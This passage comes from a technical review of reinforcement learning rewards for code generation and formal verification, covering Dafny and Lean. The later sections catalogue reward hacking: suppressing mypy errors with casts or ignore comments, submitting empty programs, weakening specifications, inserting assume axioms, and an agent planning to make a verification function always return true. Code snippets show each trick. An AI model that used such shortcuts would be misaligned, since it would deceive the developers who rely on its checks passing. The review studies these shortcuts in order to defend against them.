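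Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, gave the linter much less weight. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder with PPO, using a reward that weighted tests at 0.7 and syntax, the linter Ruff and a data-flow score at 0.1 each. Their method assigns rewards to individual tokens. When Ruff reports a problem, the tokens responsible are penalised, but the test result is spread evenly over the code because it has no location.

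The share of MBPP problems solved at the first attempt rose from 46.0% to 65.3%, and from 41.3% to 55.6% on a version with more tests. In a second experiment, the model wrote programs for a simulated service robot, and feedback from the simulator, weighted 0.8, replaced the tests. Before training, 77 of its 80 programs failed with Python errors and none completed its task. After training, 11 failed with Python errors and 14 completed their tasks.

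These gains are large, but how much the linter contributed is unknown because Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues ran no version without it. They also didn't measure whether the code became cleaner, and they list length bias as an unsolved problem. When every token can earn a reward, a longer program may receive more total reward, which gives the model an incentive to write unnecessary code.

### Do people think the code is better?

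Robeyns and Aitchison are among the few who have studied this question. Their quality score, which makes up half of the reward, draws on a published list of common code weaknesses. Besides Pylint and mypy, it uses Radon to measure complexity, Vulture to find unused code, Bandit to find security problems, and their own checks for problems such as overly broad exception handling. Standard benchmark problems were too simple to reveal differences in quality, so they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate 200 new ones. They then compared models trained with and without the quality score.

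The quality score rose for all three models, by 0.112 for Qwen 2.5 3B, 0.035 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.073 for OLMo 2 1B. A rise is expected when the reward includes the score, and it doesn't show that the code is better. Robeyns and Aitchison therefore showed people pairs of solutions to the same problem, one from each version of Qwen, in random order and without labels, and asked which was higher quality. In 78.6% of 159 comparisons, people chose the one from the model trained with the quality reward (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

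This is good evidence that the higher score reflected something people could see, at least for Qwen, but weaker evidence that the linters were the cause. The preferred version of Qwen also passed more tests (0.690 against 0.567), so some raters may have chosen its code because it was correct. Human raters did not assess OLMo, whose correctness fell.

One of the published examples bears on unnecessary code. The function adds up the items of a list whose positions are Fibonacci numbers. The version trained without the quality reward imports a module it never uses. It also catches an error for positions beyond the end of the list, although its loop collects only positions inside the list. The version trained with the quality reward has neither, and it adds type hints. But it also begins with a new guard (a check or exception handler meant to protect against a bad value or a failure):

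```python
if not data:
    return 0
```

The rest of the function would return 0 for an empty list anyway. The newer version is shorter and easier to read, but it too contains code that could be removed without changing any result.

### Would picking the best of several samples do as well?

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) gives the strongest reason for doubt. It reviews 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and retests many of the methods. Only 70 of the studies measured any kind of quality other than the one their method targeted. Many of the methods also call the model several times, but few studies gave the baseline the same number of calls.

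Kadam's baseline is *best-of-n*. The model writes n programs for a task, a script discards those that fail the example tests in the prompt, and analysers pick the remaining one with the lowest weighted count of warnings. If 30% of a model's programs are clean, there is about a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that at least one of four is clean. A method that uses four calls should therefore have to beat the best of four samples, since some of its gain over a single sample could come from having more attempts.

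One method is an analyser loop, in which the model reads up to three warnings at a time and revises its program. A revision replaces the old version only if it passes the example tests and has fewer warnings. Another is GRPO training, which rewards programs that pass their tests and have no warnings. Kadam used it on two versions of Google's open model Gemma 4, with 31 and 26 billion parameters. The trained models drew four samples and chose among them the same way the baseline did, so only the training differed.

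| Gemma 4 31B | Warnings per 1,000 lines | Complexity | Judge's rating, 1 to 5 | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 33.0% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 40.1% |
| Analyser loop, up to four calls | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 | 38.4% |
| GRPO, best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 | 38.2% |

The warnings in the first column concern maintainability. Complexity measures how deeply nested and interrupted the logic is, so lower is better. The judge is a language model that rates readability and maintainability, with an adjustment for length. The last column comes from BaxBench, which runs attacks against generated web back ends and counts the programs that both work and withstand the attacks.

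Training removed about a third of the warnings that remained after best-of-four selection, and the loop removed nearly half. On the other measures, neither method improved on best-of-four by more than the margin of error, and the judge rated the loop's code clearly lower. Results on the other models were similar, with small exceptions. On the 26-billion-parameter Gemma, the judge preferred the GRPO-trained model's code to best-of-four (4.44 against 4.27), and on one other model the loop reduced complexity. Human ratings for every method were within the margin of error of those for best-of-four.

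This need not conflict with the preference that Robeyns and Aitchison found, because they used no best-of-n baseline. The GRPO-trained Gemma also scored far above a single sample from the untrained model in the judge's ratings (4.51 against 3.74), but best-of-four selection achieved almost all of that gain without any training.

Warning counts start out as a reasonable measure of code quality. Kadam rated 440 of the programs by hand, and those with fewer warnings tended to get higher ratings (a rank correlation of −0.81). But a measure that tracks quality across varied programs can stop tracking it once a method optimises the measure directly, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, the easiest way to remove a warning may not fix whatever made the code hard to read.

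In the same experiment, training the 31-billion-parameter Gemma with a reward lowered the warning rate more than training it on filtered data. Its code had 12.9 warnings per 1,000 lines after GRPO, compared with 16.7 when Kadam used the tests and analysers to select clean programs for it to imitate. Asking for quality in the prompt was worse than either method. With one call per task, it raised the number of warnings per 1,000 lines on all four models tested.

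GRPO lowered the larger Gemma's score on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, from 96.1% with one sample before training to 88.3%, and raised the smaller one's from 89.2% to 92.9%. On contest problems published after each model's training data ended, neither model's score changed by more than the margin of error, about six points. Best-of-four selection solved fewer HumanEval+ problems than a single sample on both Gemmas, because some wrong programs pass the example tests and look clean.

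The comparison gives each method the same number of calls and chooses among samples in the same way. It favours training by not counting the training itself towards the budget. On the other hand, best-of-four needs extra samples every time, while a developer might train a model specifically to get cleaner code from one call. In a separate test of ten published training methods on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma, seven improved all their target measures over one untrained sample, three did so over the best of two, and none did over the best of about four. These counts ignore margins of error. A developer who can make only one call may still have a reason to train.

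The study is also a preprint by one author, whose employer funded it, and the other human raters were his colleagues. He wrote or adapted the code for every method himself, so a weak result could reflect a weak implementation, although he checked implementations against published results where he could. The GRPO result comes from one reward on two related models, mostly with short tasks. Human raters scored the GRPO-trained code 0.07 points above best-of-four on a five-point scale, give or take about 0.26, so the study found no clear difference but doesn't rule out an improvement of 0.3 points.

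### Fewer warnings without better code

A policy can lower its warning count without improving the code, or even while making it worse. Some of these shortcuts have appeared in training, and the others are predictions based on how the tools work, though policies may well have used those too.

| Shortcut | Status | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Submit an empty program or only comments | Observed by Yao and colleagues | Gate on tests |
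| Write code that passes static checks but ignores the task | Observed by Jain and colleagues | Gate on tests |
| Write shorter programs | Observed by Robeyns and Aitchison, with no sign of harm in the model that people rated | Gate on tests |
| Remove warnings without other improvement | Observed by Kadam | Evaluate on a measure outside the reward |
| Use catch-all types, casts or suppression comments | Predicted | Ban them or count them as warnings |
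| Add pointless uses of unused names | Predicted | Detect code that has no effect |
| Add clean but useless statements | Predicted, where the score is per line or statement | Count warnings instead of their density |

The `absolute` function from the first section shows how easily a policy could silence a type checker. Each of the last two lines below makes mypy's error for `absolute("3")` disappear:

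```python
from typing import cast

absolute("3")                 # mypy reports an error
absolute("3")  # type: ignore
absolute(cast(int, "3"))
```

The comment makes mypy ignore errors on that line. The cast makes mypy treat the text as a whole number but doesn't convert it. Declaring the function's parameter as `Any`, which is compatible with every type, would also silence the error under mypy's default settings. All three versions still crash when they run, because Python can't compare text with zero. Linters have suppression comments too, such as `# pylint: disable`.

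Requiring the code to pass its tests would catch this crash if a test reached the line. It wouldn't catch a suppression comment in code that happens to work, so the trainer needs to deal with these constructs directly. The trainer can strip suppression comments before running the checker, keep the checker's settings where the policy can't edit them, and count each `Any` or cast as a warning. Banning these constructs outright would reject some good code, since programmers have legitimate uses for all of them, for example when data arrives from outside the program in an unknown form. In an existing file, the trainer should count only the ones the policy adds.

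Unused names are harder to handle with a list of banned constructs. The policy can stop Pylint's warning about an unused argument `x` by adding the line `del x`, which only removes the name. Penalising one kind of unnecessary code would then produce another. `del` also has ordinary uses in Python, so the trainer would have to recognise that this particular use achieves nothing.

Padding a program with clean statements can raise its Pylint score, because by default the score is based on the number of messages per statement. Error density, described earlier, has the same weakness. Some of the mixtures that Ouyang and colleagues tested made programs longer without making them more accurate, but there is no evidence that Pylint in particular was the cause.

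Gating on tests is the most important of these remedies, because it removes the reward for empty and irrelevant programs. Kadam's GRPO reward required programs to pass their tests, and the trained models didn't collapse into trivial code. But a gate can't catch errors that its tests miss. The analyser loop also kept only revisions that passed the example tests, yet on the larger Gemma it scored 9.9 points lower on HumanEval+ than a single sample did. A policy can also tamper with the tests. Kadam's review cites a training run at a leading AI company in which an agent planned to make a verification function always return true.

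Static analysis can also miss the removal of necessary code. The review describes a study of repeated revisions in which adding a static-analysis gate raised the rate of hidden security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the rules didn't detect when the model removed defensive checks. A reward that counts only warnings has the same weakness, since deleting a defensive check doesn't produce a warning.

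To find out whether fewer warnings mean better code, the developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on the reward or on the analyser reports behind it. Kadam counted warnings with SonarQube, a separate analysis product, but SonarQube also took in the reports of the analysers that the methods were optimising. By that count alone, training and the analyser loop would have looked clearly successful. Complexity, the judge's ratings and the attacks on running programs gave a different result because they didn't draw on those reports. If the developer adds such a measure to the reward, or keeps using it to choose between versions of the model, the policy can start to satisfy it without improving the code.

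## How can a verifier's pass or fail become a signal a model can learn from?

A reward based on tests can give partial credit to a program that passes nine of its ten tests, but a verifier's pass or fail can't. Dafny rejects a program that lacks one loop invariant just as it rejects a program that doesn't compile. If the verdict is the only reward, a GRPO group in which every program fails provides no learning signal, because every program gets the same reward.

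When a model is asked for verified code, most groups of its attempts may contain no program that verifies. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan reports that before training, a 7-billion-parameter model had an average reward of 0.003 on a filtered set of Dafny tasks. A verified program earned 1, so at most about 0.3% of the model's programs verified. At that rate, about 98% of groups of eight contain no verified program.

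Some researchers use more of the information in the checker's report, so that failed attempts get different scores. Others keep the pass-or-fail reward and look for problems that the model can sometimes solve.

### Credit for each proof obligation

Ma and colleagues use more of the verifier's report than earlier systems trained on Dafny, such as Re:Form, which based the reward on the verdict. They build two tasks from existing verified programs, such as the array search `Find` from the first section. In *annotation repair*, the policy receives the specification and correct code, and has to restore the loop invariants and other proof annotations that Ma and colleagues removed. In *code generation*, it receives only the specification and has to write both the code and the annotations.

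The policy has up to 20 turns. On each turn it can run the verifier, execute the program on an input, check that the specification is still intact, or submit the program. In code generation, it can also call a second model for help with the proof. The verifier returns every obligation it couldn't prove, with its type and location, so the policy can revise the program. The trainer bases the score only on the verifier's results for the best submission and ignores any description of the program in the policy's output.

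Ma and colleagues sort the obligations into five kinds: postconditions, preconditions, safety (the absence of runtime errors), loop invariants and termination.

Before an episode begins, the trainer verifies the program the policy will receive and counts the unproved obligations of each kind. These counts stay fixed. If the trainer instead counted the obligations in the policy's own program, the policy could raise the share it had proved by adding the loop invariant `true`, which always holds.

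Let N be the fixed count for a kind of obligation c, e the number of failures of that kind in a submission, and w the weight of that kind. The *obligation ratio* is the weighted average of the shares proved, taken over the kinds that occur in the task:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\, N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

The weights depend on what the policy has to write.

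| Kind of obligation | Weight when writing code and proof | Weight when writing only the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Postconditions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Preconditions | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Safety | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Loop invariants | 0.25 | 1 |
| Termination | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose a code generation task has three postconditions and two safety obligations. A submission meets both safety obligations but fails one postcondition. Its ratio is

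$$\Omega = \frac{1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times 1}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.78$$

The next table shows a group of four failed attempts at this task. A pass-or-fail reward gives each of them 0, so it can't rank them. The last column gives the advantages when the obligation ratio is the reward.

| Attempt | Postconditions proved | Safety proved | Pass-or-fail reward | Obligation ratio | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
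| Doesn't compile | – | – | 0 | 0 | −1.36 |
| Safe but proves no postcondition | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.15 |
| Proves some of each | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0.39 | +0.05 |
| One postcondition short | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0.78 | +1.46 |

(The formula alone would give the first program a ratio of 1, because a program that doesn't compile produces no failed obligations. The trainer therefore sets its ratio to 0.)

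Because safety has a low weight, the program that proves no postcondition scores 0.33 instead of the 0.5 it would get with equal weights. Ma and colleagues warn that on DafnyBench, their main set of tasks, equal weights would give a program that compiles but proves nothing important about as high a score as one that proves the postcondition for a simple case.

A program that verifies receives a bonus of 2 on top of its ratio, for a total of 3 on a code generation task. If the program that didn't compile had verified instead, the advantage of the program one postcondition short would have dropped from +1.46 to −0.32. Partial credit therefore distinguishes between failures while a task is unsolved, but stops reinforcing them once a group contains a success. An episode without any submission scores −1.5, because early in training most submissions score close to zero and the policy may otherwise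 stop submitting. A separate audit, covered in the next section, penalises programs that change the specification or assume what they should prove.

The obligation ratio doesn't measure how close a program is to being right. `Find` has three postconditions: the result lies between 0 and the length of the array, the element at that position (if there is one) equals `x`, and no earlier element equals `x`. A version that returns 0 without looking at the array meets the first and third, because 0 is in range and no element comes before position 0. It therefore gets as much credit for its postconditions as a correct search whose proof of one postcondition fails. The ratio is also coarse, because the median DafnyBench specification has only two postconditions. If a task has a single obligation, every failed attempt still scores 0.

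In a group with no verified program, GRPO could reinforce the version that returns 0. The bonus limits this risk because a verified program always scores far higher. In the DafnyBench runs, the reward and the share of verified programs rose together, so the policies don't seem to have converged on programs that earn only partial credit.

### Hidden probes and a proof specialist

A specification defines what a program must guarantee but not which intermediate facts its proof needs. In annotation repair, where a reference proof exists, Ma and colleagues test for those facts with *hidden probes*, which are annotations from the reference proof that are withheld from the policy. The trainer inserts each probe as an assertion at its original place in the submitted program, and the verifier tries to prove it from the policy's annotations.

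For `Find`, one probe would assert at the start of each pass through the loop that no element before the current position equals `x`. If the policy has stated only that the position stays within the array, the verifier can't prove the assertion, so the probe fails.

The probe should be an assertion rather than another loop invariant, because the verifier could use an invariant in its own proof. When it checks that an iteration of the loop preserves the invariants, it may assume that all of them held before that iteration. Ma and colleagues tested this with programs whose only annotations were empty invariants such as `true`. These programs passed most of the probes when the probes were inserted as invariants, but only about a third as many when the probes were isolated assertions.

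The trainer also discards any probe that the verifier can prove without annotations, since the policy would otherwise get credit for doing nothing. On DafnyBench this removes about two thirds of the probes and leaves most tasks with none. The probes therefore add information mainly on harder tasks, and no published comparison isolates their effect. A valid proof that uses a different approach from the reference proof may fail some probes, but the bonus still puts it above every failed attempt.

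Code generation uses a *proof specialist* instead of probes. The specialist is a copy of the model that Ma and colleagues trained on annotation repair before fixing its weights. Whenever the policy submits a program, the specialist replaces the annotations with its own and leaves the code unchanged. The trainer scores both versions and keeps the higher score, so poor annotations from the specialist can't lower the policy's score.

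In 165 of the 1,589 held-out episodes of DafnyBench code generation, the policy's own version failed but the specialist's verified. This raised the share of verified episodes from 61.9% to 72.3%. Most of the specialist's attempts changed nothing or still failed, and at 1.7 billion parameters its help made no clear difference to the final result.

When the specialist makes a failing program pass, GRPO reinforces every token the policy wrote, including the inadequate annotations, so the policy could learn to leave the proof to the specialist. Ma and colleagues looked for this effect and found almost no difference. Policies wrote 7.00 lines of proof per program with the specialist and 7.11 without it.

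### What did partial credit add?

DafnyBench consists of human-written Dafny programs, such as textbook algorithms and small libraries. The main comparison uses a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters. The pass-or-fail run had the same environment, settings and number of training steps, and it also had a specialist trained with the pass-or-fail reward. The figures are the percentage of held-out tasks (those kept out of training) whose final program verified and passed the audit.

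| DafnyBench, 35B model | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Imitation of reference solutions | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Obligation-based reward, no specialist | – | 88.7 |
| Obligation-based reward, full method | 76.7 | 93.5 |

Training the model to imitate finished proofs made it worse. It learned to write a whole proof in one turn, while the evaluation allowed up to 20 turns of revision. Ma and colleagues suggest that a finished proof doesn't show the model what to try when its current proof fails.

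On code generation, the model trained with the full method passed verification on 28 more of the 124 held-out tasks than the model trained with the pass-or-fail reward. On annotation repair, it passed on two more of 129. For every method, Ma and colleagues report the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that did best on these same held-out tasks. They tested a checkpoint every five steps, and the 35B runs lasted 110 to 185 steps, so each reported rate is the highest of more than 20 and is probably somewhat inflated. All the trained models had this advantage, so it can't easily explain the 28-task gap on code generation. The two-task gap on annotation repair could be chance.

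To explain the gain, Ma and colleagues point to groups in which every attempt fails, where only the obligation-based reward provides any signal. But the gain was very uneven across the two tasks, and the untrained model did almost equally well on both, so all-fail groups can explain the difference only if they were much more common in code generation. The averages don't show whether they were. A model with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem on any attempt would fail all eight attempts in about one group in 6,600. A model that always solved two thirds of the problems and never solved the others would have the same average, but a third of its groups would fail completely.

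The difference may also arise because partial credit reveals more about progress in code generation than in annotation repair. In code generation, a policy that gets part of the program right can prove some of the postconditions and earn credit for them. In annotation repair, the code is already correct and the only thing missing can be a single invariant. Most of those tasks have no probes to show whether the policy is getting closer. Consistent with this, the share of episodes whose first submission verified rose during training from 52.8% to 66.9% in code generation, but fell slightly in annotation repair, from 46.8% to 42.9%.

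The specialist explains only a small part of the gain. The run with the obligation-based reward still reached 88.7% without a specialist, well above the pass-or-fail run with one. Annotation repair also had room to improve. Claude Opus 4.7 verified 95.4% of those tasks in the same test, so the 35B model seems to be limited by its skill at writing proofs.

Smaller models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gained only 8 to 13 points on code generation. Ma and colleagues compared partial credit with a pass-or-fail reward only at 35 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much partial credit contributed to the smaller models' gains.

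Partial credit can't make up for ability that a model lacks. SWE-Proof is a harder benchmark, in which each task is to write a verified Python model of the behaviour that a real bug fix requires. Its median specification has 117 lines, compared with 16 in DafnyBench. On annotation repair, the 35B model went from 3.1% to 68.8%, and nearly all of its early reward was partial credit. Models with up to 14 billion parameters never got above 3.4% with the same reward. The 35B result is the clearest sign that graded rewards can get learning started when almost nothing verifies, but there is no pass-or-fail run to compare it with. Its percentages also don't match the described test set of 58 tasks but would fit a set of 32, so the sample may have been smaller.

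The choice of algorithm matters too. Ma and colleagues tried the same reward with a second network that estimates an episode's expected score, as in PPO. The training reward rose while the share of verified programs fell. They attribute this to the second network learning to predict the large penalties but not the obligation ratio, so that the policy learned to avoid penalties more than to complete proofs. They also chose not to reward individual turns, because doing so gave the policy a small incentive to pad episodes with useless turns.

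Ma and colleagues tested whether the policy's learning extended beyond DafnyBench, using a version of HumanEval in Verus, a verifier for Rust. The model had trained on neither Rust nor Verus. It verified 34 of 93 code generation tasks, compared with 16 before training. On annotation repair it verified 11 of 84, compared with 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These tasks were not used to choose the checkpoint, so the code generation result is good evidence of some transfer. The transfer was still far from complete. In 70.4% of its turns on Verus code generation, the trained model wrote no action that the environment could execute, up from 51.0% before training.

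### One attempt or four

Tan's experiments gave much coarser partial credit. In the single-attempt runs, a program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it built but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. The first run used 618 programming problems translated into Dafny. Many of their specifications were so weak, or revealed so much of the answer, that a program could verify without doing the intended task. Tan therefore filtered a larger collection for faithful, non-trivial specifications, which left 919 training tasks and 230 held-out ones.

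The third run gave the policy up to four attempts at each task. After a failure, the next prompt contained the task, the failed program and the verifier's diagnostics. The reward for a program that verified on attempt t was 0.75 to the power t − 1, which gives 1, 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42 for the four attempts.

| Run | Model | Held-out measure | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
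| One attempt, original tasks | 7B | Average reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| One attempt, filtered tasks | 7B | Average reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| Up to four attempts, filtered tasks | 30B | Share verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

Tan's 30B model verified 5.4% of the filtered tasks within four attempts before training and 31.1% after. This is a fairer comparison than the one in Tan's abstract, which reports an improvement in the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The 9.7% is the 7B model's average reward, which includes partial credit. A model whose programs all built but never verified would score 10%, so that figure alone doesn't show that the 7B model verified anything by the end of training. Tan acknowledges that the model, reward, training setup and number of attempts all changed between the two results.

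That is still a large gain, but little of it came from repairing failed programs. Of the 90 logged held-out episodes that succeeded, 87 did so on the first attempt. Only three of the 233 episodes that began with a failure recovered. The policy first learned to return its answer in the required format, then to write programs that built, and later, more slowly, to write programs that passed verification.

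After a failed first attempt, the policy switched to empty or nearly empty programs in more than half of the episodes in the training logs. In one case, it wrote a reasonable loop whose invariant Dafny couldn't prove on entry, then replaced the whole attempt with an empty body. The reward did little to discourage this, because an empty body that builds earns 0.1, the same as a program that lacks only one invariant.

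In Ma and colleagues' DafnyBench code generation, by contrast, 53.7% of the held-out episodes that began with a failed submission ended in success late in training, up from 38.2% early on. Their reward distinguishes an empty program from a nearly finished one, but their policy also had more turns, kept the whole conversation in context and could consult the verifier before submitting. The models and tasks differ too, so we can't tell from these runs how much of the difference comes from the reward.

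### What Lean returns

While someone is writing a proof, Lean returns the current *tactic state*, which consists of the facts available so far and the goals that remain. In the first section's theorem that `absolute x` is never negative, the tactic `split` replaces one goal with two. One is to prove 0 ≤ −x given that x is negative, and the other is to prove 0 ≤ x given that it isn't. When a tactic fails, Lean returns an error and its location.

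The final verdict is much less detailed, because the kernel either accepts a proof of the stated theorem or doesn't. A proof with one gap shows only that the theorem follows from the missing claim, which may be false or as hard to prove as the theorem itself. Developers therefore usually give a whole proof a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise.

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes an attempt to turn Lean's error reports into a graded reward, which has not yet produced favourable results. This is probably difficult because the goals depend on how the model chooses to prove the theorem. Using `split` is progress, yet it doubles the number of open goals. A policy could also earn reward by stating and proving several easy lemmas, even if none helps with the theorem. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem in Dafny because the specification fixes the obligations in advance. A theorem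 often has a single conclusion, so it has no comparable set of obligations to count.

Developers of Lean provers have therefore relied more on changing the problems. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses a large general model to sketch a proof as a series of intermediate claims, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of each claim's proof. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters then tries to prove each claim separately. It may assume the earlier claims, which keeps each problem small. If it proves all of them, a program combines their proofs into a complete proof.

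These sketches provide training material in two ways. Some theorems are too hard for the small prover to solve in one go, but it can prove every intermediate claim. Ren and colleagues assembled those proofs into hundreds of complete ones for the large model to imitate. They also used the claims as training problems, both with and without the earlier claims as assumptions. A prover that can't prove a theorem can therefore still learn from proving part of it, and Lean checks each part in full.

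In the reinforcement learning stage, Ren and colleagues used GRPO with 32 proofs per theorem and a reward of 1 or 0 for each proof. They kept only problems that the model found hard but could sometimes solve, which reduces the number of groups in which every proof passes or every proof fails. Early in training they added a penalty for proofs that left out claims in the model's own plan, and they report that this improved accuracy on complex theorems. The final model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 82.4% of the MiniF2F competition problems within 32 attempts. This shows that a pass-or-fail reward can work well if the training problems are at the right level of difficulty.

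*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which builds proofs one tactic at a time. Lean executes each tactic and returns the new proof state. Each tactic subtracts 1 point from the reward until the proof is complete, so a proof with unnecessary steps scores lower than a shorter one. A network learns from experience to predict the total reward from any state, and so estimates how much of the proof is left. A tree search uses these estimates to decide which unfinished proofs to continue. Partial credit for an unfinished proof therefore comes from the network's estimates rather than from Lean.

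When a proof splits into separate goals, AlphaProof uses the lowest of their values instead of the sum. If one goal needs three more tactics and another needs five, the value is −5, not −8, so the estimate reflects the longest remaining branch.

Hubert and colleagues also made use of false statements. A language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, many of which may differ from the originals. AlphaProof randomly tried either to prove or to disprove each one, so it could still learn from a mistranslated statement that had no proof by disproving it. A policy that can only submit programs can't learn this way from a programming task with an impossible specification.

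For the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues generated variants of each problem, such as simplifications and generalisations, and trained AlphaProof on those before it returned to the original. On two sets of competition problems, this raised the share solved by 15 percentage points compared with a search that used 12 hours of processor time per problem. But it took up to hundreds of processor-days per problem, so it is hardly practical for writing ordinary software.

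### Does training on mathematics help with code?

Verified programming in Lean requires some of the same skills as mathematics, since the model must prove statements about numbers, lists and arrays. The model must also write a program and find loop invariants strong enough to prove it correct.

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) combines the two styles of verification. The model writes a program with loops and mutable variables, and its invariants. A tool inside Lean turns these into proof obligations, and an SMT solver proves as many as it can. Language models then try to prove the rest with Lean tactics. If a model judges that its goal can't be proved, it can request a change to the program or its invariants. Each obligation has a name linked to its invariant, so proofs that are still valid can be reused after the change.

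WybeCoder doesn't train the models, but its results show how much this saved progress helps. On Verina, a benchmark of verified programming tasks, it wasn't always an advantage. Claude 4.5 Opus solved 74.1% of the tasks by revising its whole answer after each error, and 66.7% when separate agents worked on the goals. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with separate goals (57.7% against 55.6%). The approach helped with Heapsort, a sorting algorithm that is difficult to verify. Claude 4.5 Opus completed it with 357 agents, after Gloeckle and colleagues had divided the algorithm into three parts by hand and written a specification for each.

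Models trained on mathematical proofs did worse than general ones. The 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 20.0% of the Verina benchmark. GPT-5 solved 57.7% with separate goals, but only 40.7% when paired with Goedel Prover, another theorem-proving model, even though the pair could use four times as many agents. This suggests that skill at competition mathematics isn't enough to verify programs.

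Mathematical training may still be useful for code, despite this result. The specialised provers are smaller than the general models, and the unfamiliar notation may have hurt their performance. GPT-5 and its competitors have surely been trained on a lot of mathematics too. Isolating the effect would require comparing the same model with and without the mathematical training, on the same programming tasks and with the same budget.

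However, Harmonic, which built the olympiad mathematics prover Aristotle, has reported solving 96.8% of Verina. Gloeckle and colleagues question what this figure measures, because many Verina specifications contain a function that already computes the answer, and a model can copy it into the program. In their tests, GPT-5 solved 75.1% of the tasks when such shortcuts counted and 51.9% when they didn't.

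## How can a model satisfy a verifier without doing the task, and what stops it?

A model that copies the answer out of a Verina specification still produces a correct program. Other shortcuts produce a program that passes the verifier but doesn't do what the developer wanted. The three main kinds need different defences.

### Three ways to earn a worthless pass

The model can *change what has to be proved*. In the first section, `Abs` had to return the absolute value of every whole number. Dafny also verifies this version:

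```dafny
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  requires 0 <= x
  ensures (y == x || y == -x) && 0 <= y
{
  y := x;
}
```

The new precondition excludes negative numbers, the only inputs that needed any work. The model can get the same result by weakening the postcondition. If it deletes `0 <= y`, the one-line body verifies for every input, even without a precondition.

The model can also leave the specification alone and *have the verifier accept a claim unproved*. Dafny lets programmers write assumptions, which are useful while a proof is unfinished. With the original specification restored, this body verifies:

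```dafny
{
  y := 0;
  assume {:axiom} y == x || y == -x;
}
```

Dafny treats the assumption as a fact, but the program returns 0 for every number when it runs. In Lean, `sorry` or a newly declared axiom also lets a model assume a claim instead of proving it.

Finally, the model can *prove a specification that doesn't say what the developer wanted*. Here is a sorting method with an incomplete postcondition:

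```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The specification for `Sort` requires the result to be in order but doesn't require it to contain the elements of `a`, so an empty list satisfies it. A trainer can catch an altered specification or a new assumption by comparing the submission with the original task, but can't catch the fault in `Sort` this way because it was already in the original task.

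### When the model writes the specification

A model can weaken a specification most easily when its task is to write it. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to take a Dafny program without a specification and return it with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. Most of the programs were translated from Python, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications. The models first learned to imitate a few thousand examples and then trained with GRPO.

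The initial reward gave credit for compiling and for verifying. A specification verifies if Dafny can prove it is true of the code, and the easiest statements to prove are those that hold whatever the code does. The policy learned to leave out clauses that might fail and to write postconditions such as `500 <= 5000` and `"abc" == "abc"`.

Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for specifications that are at least as strong as the reference. Let P stand for the preconditions of a specification and Q for its postconditions. The new specification has to satisfy two conditions:

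$$P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{new}} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (Q_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow Q_{\text{ref}})$$

The new specification must allow every input that the reference specification allows, and any result it permits for those inputs must also satisfy the reference. Dafny checks both conditions.

Suppose the code correctly implements `Abs`, and the reference specification requires x to be at least −1000 and guarantees only that y is not negative. Dafny would verify all three specifications below, but only the last would earn the extra reward.

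| New specification | Allows all the reference's inputs? | Postcondition strong enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No precondition; y = y | Yes | No, it permits y = −1 |
| x ≥ 0; y = x and y ≥ 0 | No, it excludes x = −5 | Yes |
| No precondition; y = x or y = −x, and y ≥ 0 | Yes | Yes |

The last specification is stronger than the reference, so the policy can improve on what Claude wrote. However, the comparison has to be used together with verification, because the postcondition `false` implies every other postcondition and would count as stronger than any reference, even though no program that returns can satisfy it.

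Padding a strong specification with `500 <= 5000` doesn't change its meaning, so the comparison gives the same reward with or without it.

On 512 held-out programs of the same type as the training data, the results were as follows.

| Model | Percentage of specifications | Imitation only | Reward for verifying | With strength reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Verified | 33.6 | 92.8 | 65.8 |
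| 0.5B | At least as strong as reference | 18.0 | 20.7 | 30.1 |
| 3B | Verified | 48.0 | 85.2 | 75.0 |
| 3B | At least as strong as reference | 26.6 | 30.7 | 44.7 |
| 14B | Verified | 62.9 | 92.6 | 85.9 |
| 14B | At least as strong as reference | 34.2 | 37.3 | 55.3 |

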